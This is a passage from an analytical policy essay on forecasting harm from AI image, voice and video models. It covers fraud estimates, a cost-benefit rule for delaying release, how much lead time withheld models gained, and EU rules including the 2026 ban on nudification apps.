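Estimating the harm from AI from such totals requires knowing how many of the frauds used a generated voice or face, and how many of those would have worked without it. Suppose 1,000 people lose $10,000 each to callers who claim to be a relative in trouble, and 40% of the callers use a cloned voice. A newspaper could fairly report $4 million of "AI-enabled" fraud. But if three-quarters of the people fooled by a cloned voice would also have been fooled by an ordinary actor on a bad line, AI added only $1 million to the losses.

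Victims can't supply the first number reliably. People in Barrington and colleagues' experiment accepted a clone as the same speaker about 80% of the time, so the victims of the best clones are the least likely to mention AI when they complain. Others may blame AI for a call from a human impostor because that is less embarrassing. These errors skew the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Banks could do better by keeping recordings of disputed calls and having a random sample examined each year, which would at least show a trend.

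### The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic

In 2022 Europol's report *Facing Reality?* stated that experts expected as much as 90% of online content to be synthetically generated by 2026. Journalists, companies and politicians have since repeated the figure, usually citing Europol. Europol hadn't measured or modelled anything. The figure appears to come from Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes*, in which Victor Riparbelli, the head of the video-generation company Synthesia, guessed that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video within three to five years. Europol's version covers all online content, not only video, and attributes the forecast to experts rather than to the head of one company that sold synthetic video.

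The year is nearly over, and the available measurements, which mostly concern text, don't support the claim. In April 2025 the search-marketing company Ahrefs ran a detector over 900,000 newly published web pages and found some AI-written text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% seemed to be written entirely by AI. Another marketing firm, Graphite, estimated that AI wrote about half of the new English-language articles in its sample. Detectors make mistakes, and both samples consist of new pages, which are a small part of everything online.

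The same set of pages yields a figure of 2.5% or 74% depending on whether a page with one generated paragraph counts as synthetic, so a forecast of "synthetic content" is useless without a definition. It would also need to state whether the share is of what exists, what people upload or what they watch. None of these would be a forecast of harm, because a million generated pictures of kitchens add more to the total than the 43,000 videos that the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted at its peak in 2023, which showed about 3,800 real people in sexual scenes.

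## Deciding on release under an uncertain forecast

A developer with a finished model has to decide when to release it, to whom and in what form, even if the forecasts of harm are poor. How good a forecast has to be depends on the price of caution. A precaution is worth taking if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model has the harmful capability, H is the harm the precaution would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the precaution.

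Suppose delaying a video model by a year would lose 1 unit of value, but would prevent 10 units of harm if the model can convincingly impersonate private people. The delay is worthwhile if the probability that the model can do this is above 10%.

A test can be worth nearly as much as a delay costs. If p is 15%, releasing at once carries an expected harm of 1.5, and delaying costs 1. With a perfectly accurate test, the developer would delay only if the model has the capability, for an expected cost of 0.15, which is 0.85 less than delaying without testing. Real tests are worth less because they are imperfect, but showing clips to 200 viewers costs very little compared with holding back a product for a year.

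The rule counts everyone's losses, but the developer pays for the delay while other people suffer most of the harm. If fines, lawsuits and lost customers pass a tenth of the harm back to the developer, its H is 1 instead of 10, and the delay breaks even for the developer only if the capability is certain.

### If somebody else will release it anyway

If a rival or an open-weight release will provide the same capability in six months, a one-year delay prevents only the first half of the year's harm, assuming that harm would be spread evenly.

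| Situation | Harm a year's delay prevents | Delay pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has the capability | 10 | 10% |
| Even chance of a rival in six months | 7.5 | 13% |
| Certain rival in six months | 5 | 20% |
| The same capability is already public | 0 | Never |

The developer can improve on these figures by ending the delay when the rival's model appears. If the cost also builds up evenly, a six-month delay costs 0.5 and prevents 5, so the threshold is again 10%. Ending the delay early doesn't help if most of the cost comes from losing first place in the market.

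The last row is too pessimistic in practice, because two tools with the same capability can do very different amounts of harm. Programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years when xAI put one inside X, yet the number of victims rose sharply. A forecaster therefore has to consider how the rival's tool will compare on price, ease of use and filtering, as well as picture quality.

Two developers can also release early because each expects the other to release. If both put p at 15% and neither expects a rival, both delay. If each expects the other to release in six months, the threshold for delaying rises to 20% and both release now, although both would have waited if they could have trusted each other to wait.

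### How much time withheld models gained

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have all held back media models at least partly because they feared misuse. The table gives the date each company showed its model and the dates when the public could do roughly the same thing with another tool.

| Withheld model | Shown | Similar hosted service | Similar downloadable model | Lead time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
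| Google's Imagen (images) | May 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 2 to 3 months |
| Google's Imagen Video | October 2022 | Runway's Gen-2, June 2023 | ModelScope, March 2023 | 5 to 8 months |
| Meta's Voicebox (speech) | June 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | XTTS, September 2023 | None to 3 months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | March 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | XTTS, September 2023 | None |
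| Microsoft's VALL-E 2 (speech) | June 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | CosyVoice, July 2024 | None to 1 month |

"Similar" here means that the tool did the same job, though not necessarily as well. ModelScope's clips were small, blurry and about two seconds long, while Imagen Video made five-second high-definition clips. Microsoft reported that VALL-E 2 matched human recordings on standard tests of read speech, and outsiders could not check whether CosyVoice came close. The true lead times may therefore be somewhat longer. They could also be shorter, since a slow downloadable program called Tortoise could already copy voices in 2022.

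Even so, none of these companies seems to have gained a year. If a full year's delay would prevent harm of 10, a three-month lead prevents 2.5, and delay is worthwhile for a developer that bears the full loss of 1 only if p is above 40%.

Some companies that withheld their models shortened their own lead by publishing the method. Google described Imagen's design in a paper, and in April 2023 the DeepFloyd group, part of Stability AI, released a downloadable model closely based on it. F5-TTS, a downloadable voice model from October 2024, learned by filling in missing stretches of speech, much as Voicebox had. If a company publishes the method but keeps the weights, the delay lasts only until someone else pays to train a similar model. But publication also gave everyone who read the papers early warning of the capabilities that were coming.

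Voice Engine is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the model to late 2022. The company began showing it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies that September, and in November offered developers six preset voices recorded by actors. It restricted only the ability to copy a new voice from a 15-second sample, which it limited to a small group of partners. Under the conditions listed in OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let individual users create their own voices. In June 2024 voice cloning was still not widely available.

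Splitting the product this way kept the cost of the precaution, C, low because OpenAI could still sell ordinary speech while withholding the function a fraudster would want most. When C is that low, even a lead of a month or two may justify the precaution.

OpenAI gained less from the warning than it could have. In March 2024 it publicly urged banks to phase out voice recognition for account access. This was good advice, but ElevenLabs had already been letting customers clone voices for fourteen months. OpenAI could have given the same advice soon after it built the model, using a recorded demonstration and without releasing a product.

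### Arguments about when to release

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, 2019) urges researchers to treat release as a set of options instead of a yes-or-no choice. A team can vary what it releases (a paper, the code or the trained weights), when, and to whom. It can also tie the release to an event instead of a date, such as when a good detector exists. Ovadya and Whittlestone deliberately did not recommend one policy for every model. They thought researchers should work with people who understand misuse, and that the field needed institutions to handle restricted releases, because each team would otherwise have to improvise.

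Irene Solaiman, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), arranged release options in six steps: fully closed, staged access, a hosted service, access through an API, downloadable weights, and fully open. Each step lets in more outside researchers and makes misuse harder to control. A developer can reverse any of the first four but not the last two, so somebody who shares Collingridge's preference for reversible choices would want strong evidence before releasing the weights. Solaiman also described the drawbacks of staying closed, above all that power stays with a few companies and outsiders can't check their claims. Voice Engine was on two steps at once, with preset voices available through an API and cloning still in staged access.

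In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, OpenAI's Bill Peebles defended the release of Sora 2 by saying that the company releases technology in steps to avoid "dropping bombshells on the world". It wants to "co-evolve society with the technology" by letting people see what is possible and work out rules while the models are still fairly limited.

This argument depends on how much later harm people can avoid by adapting. Suppose an early release does 2 units of harm, and a more powerful later model would do 10 to an unprepared public. If getting used to the early model reduces the later harm by 30%, the early release prevents 3 units and is worthwhile. If the reduction is only 5%, it prevents 0.5 and isn't. Adaptation could plausibly reduce harm from fraud a lot, since banks can change their checks and families can agree on a password. It would probably reduce harm from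 sexual images much less, because being familiar with fakes doesn't help someone whose classmates are passing round a fake picture of her. The argument is also weaker if viewers adapt by distrusting genuine footage.

An example from Peebles' colleagues counts against the need for a public release. They had not expected users to care so much about putting themselves into videos, a feature they called cameos, until they tested the app inside the company and cameos took over the feed within days. That test was enough to reveal the product's main use, though a few hundred employees are unlikely to reveal how strangers would abuse it.

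Critics reply that a company experiments on the public when it releases a model to find out what happens. In November 2025 the campaign group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 and accused it of a pattern of rushing unsafe products to market. A GZERO Media commentator had earlier made a similar complaint about the much more cautious Voice Engine trial. The commentator argued that OpenAI didn't need a limited test to understand the risks, because criminals had already imitated Joe Biden in robocalls and children in calls to their parents.

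The philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts the comparison and asks when an experiment is acceptable. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts the principles of medical research. The experimenters should have no other reasonable way to learn the same thing, should contain the hazards and scale up gradually, and should let the people affected influence the trial or leave it. OpenAI met some of these conditions with Sora 2 by starting with invitations and requiring consent for cameos. But a viewer who mistakes a fake clip for news has not agreed to take part and can't withdraw. OpenAI had also not published a pre-release viewer test, the obvious alternative. That seems a stronger objection than the general charge of experimenting, because developers learn something from every release that they couldn't have known beforehand.

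### Deciding the response in advance

By the time a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, the launch may be only two weeks away, and many people will have reasons to discount the result. A commitment made earlier fixes the response before anyone knows who will lose by it. To be checkable, the commitment must specify a measurement, a threshold, an action and a person with the authority to carry it out.

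Google said it would not release Imagen Video or its code until it had mitigated its concerns about misuse and bias, but it named no test that would show when it had done so. A developer could instead promise to switch off uploads of photographs of real people if viewers' ability to tell its best generated clips of real speakers from real footage (d′) falls below 0.3. The promise would also commit it to keeping uploads off until it can verify those people's consent, and to warning banks 90 days before switching them back on.

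The developer should act somewhat before the measured value reaches the threshold. In a test with 200 viewers, the true value could easily be 0.28 when the measured value is 0.35. Acting at 0.4 will cause some false alarms, but it makes the model unlikely to cross the threshold unnoticed.

A rival's release is the hardest case to cover in a commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This follows from the decision rule, because delaying prevents less harm once a rival's system is out. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. A narrower clause would let the developer drop only the precautions that the rival's release has made useless. For example, if an open-weight model can clone any voice, withholding a cloning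 tool achieves little, but warning banks becomes more urgent.

### Forecasting duties in the European code of practice

European law has turned part of this decision into a procedure. Companies can voluntarily use the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In 2025 OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

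Companies that sign have several duties before release:

- They divide each serious risk into tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
- They estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain the assumptions behind it.
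- They gather wider evidence, for which the code suggests forecasts of trends in computing power, data and algorithms.
- They go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak tests and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting or withholding the model.
- They report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, on the conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

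The timeline estimates are forecasts with a threshold and a date. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy, so it could compare them with what happened. But the code has no rule for scoring the forecasts, and each company sets its own thresholds. A company that sets its next tier high enough can truthfully report that it is years from reaching it.

These forecasting duties probably don't apply to most media models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a text-to-image or text-to-video model normally counts as a general-purpose model if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, some of which don't apply to open-source releases. The forecasting duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission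 can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs gave two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, as examples of what they had in mind.

MAGI-2's training compute, roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, is well above the lower line and about one-fourteenth of the upper one. Sand.ai increased training compute about fourteenfold between the preview and the full version, so another increase of that size would reach the upper line. Google does not publish Gemini Omni's training compute, and OpenAI did not publish Sora 2's, so outsiders can't tell which side of the line those models are on.

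Even above the compute threshold, the code would cover a media model's risks unevenly. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is close to the risks image and video models are known for, and the company has to identify any others itself. Compute is also a poor guide to abuse, since an offender needs only a small, modified open-weight model to make sexual pictures of one person.

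### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU's newest rule, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

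A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for such material. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general system without adequate safeguards, and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require the user to make significant technical changes. This second rule obliges developers to forecast what people will try to do with a model and whether its filters will stop them. A public warning like the 2025 letter about Grok Imagine would now help to show that an outcome was foreseeable, and a staff member's estimate of how often the bot complied would help to show that it was reproducible.

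The ban would have missed much of what Grok produced a few months later. The regulation does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible, and most of the pictures on X showed people in bikinis or underwear. The ban on use also leaves out most of the people who make such pictures, because it covers "deployers", and the AI Act does not count someone acting purely for personal reasons as one. National criminal law applies instead to, for example, a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph.

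Responsibility is harder to determine for open-weight models. If adapting one to depict a particular child counts as a significant technical change, the original developer may not be responsible. The regulation's only guidance is that safeguards and corrections should be reasonable for the system and the way its developer released it, so courts will probably have to decide who is responsible. The regulation also allows developers to generate abuse material to check that they comply, where national law gives them a defence. This removes one European obstacle to the tests they have so far been unable to run.

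Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities do most of the enforcing (Kitson, 2026). The fines change the release decision for a large company, because the developer now bears far more of the harm. They may not change much for an anonymous website. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*), though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

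### Which rules act in time

| Rule | When it acts | Which media models it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: timelines, tiers and the decision to proceed | Before release | Those with systemic risk, if the developer signed |
| EU Digital Services Act: risk assessment | Every year, and before a very large platform adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on risk | Those built into such platforms |
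| EU nudification ban | Binding from release, but authorities usually step in later | All that can make the banned material |
| EU marking and labelling | When somebody makes or publishes a picture or clip | Nearly all |
| US Take It Down Act: removal within 48 hours | After a victim complains | Any, since it covers the image and not the model |

The labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Labels can reduce deception but do little for the victims of sexual fakes.

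The nudification ban works partly before release and partly after it. A careful developer will test its filters before release because the law applies from the first day. But no authority has to approve the model beforehand, so a careless developer can release it and wait for complaints. The regulation also expressly lets developers keep building models technically able to make such images, and controls only what they put on the market.

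The rules that apply before release have a large gap on impersonation. A company can train a video model with 10²⁴ operations, make it very good at copying a stranger's face and voice, and offer it in Europe without forecasting that ability or testing it on any viewers.
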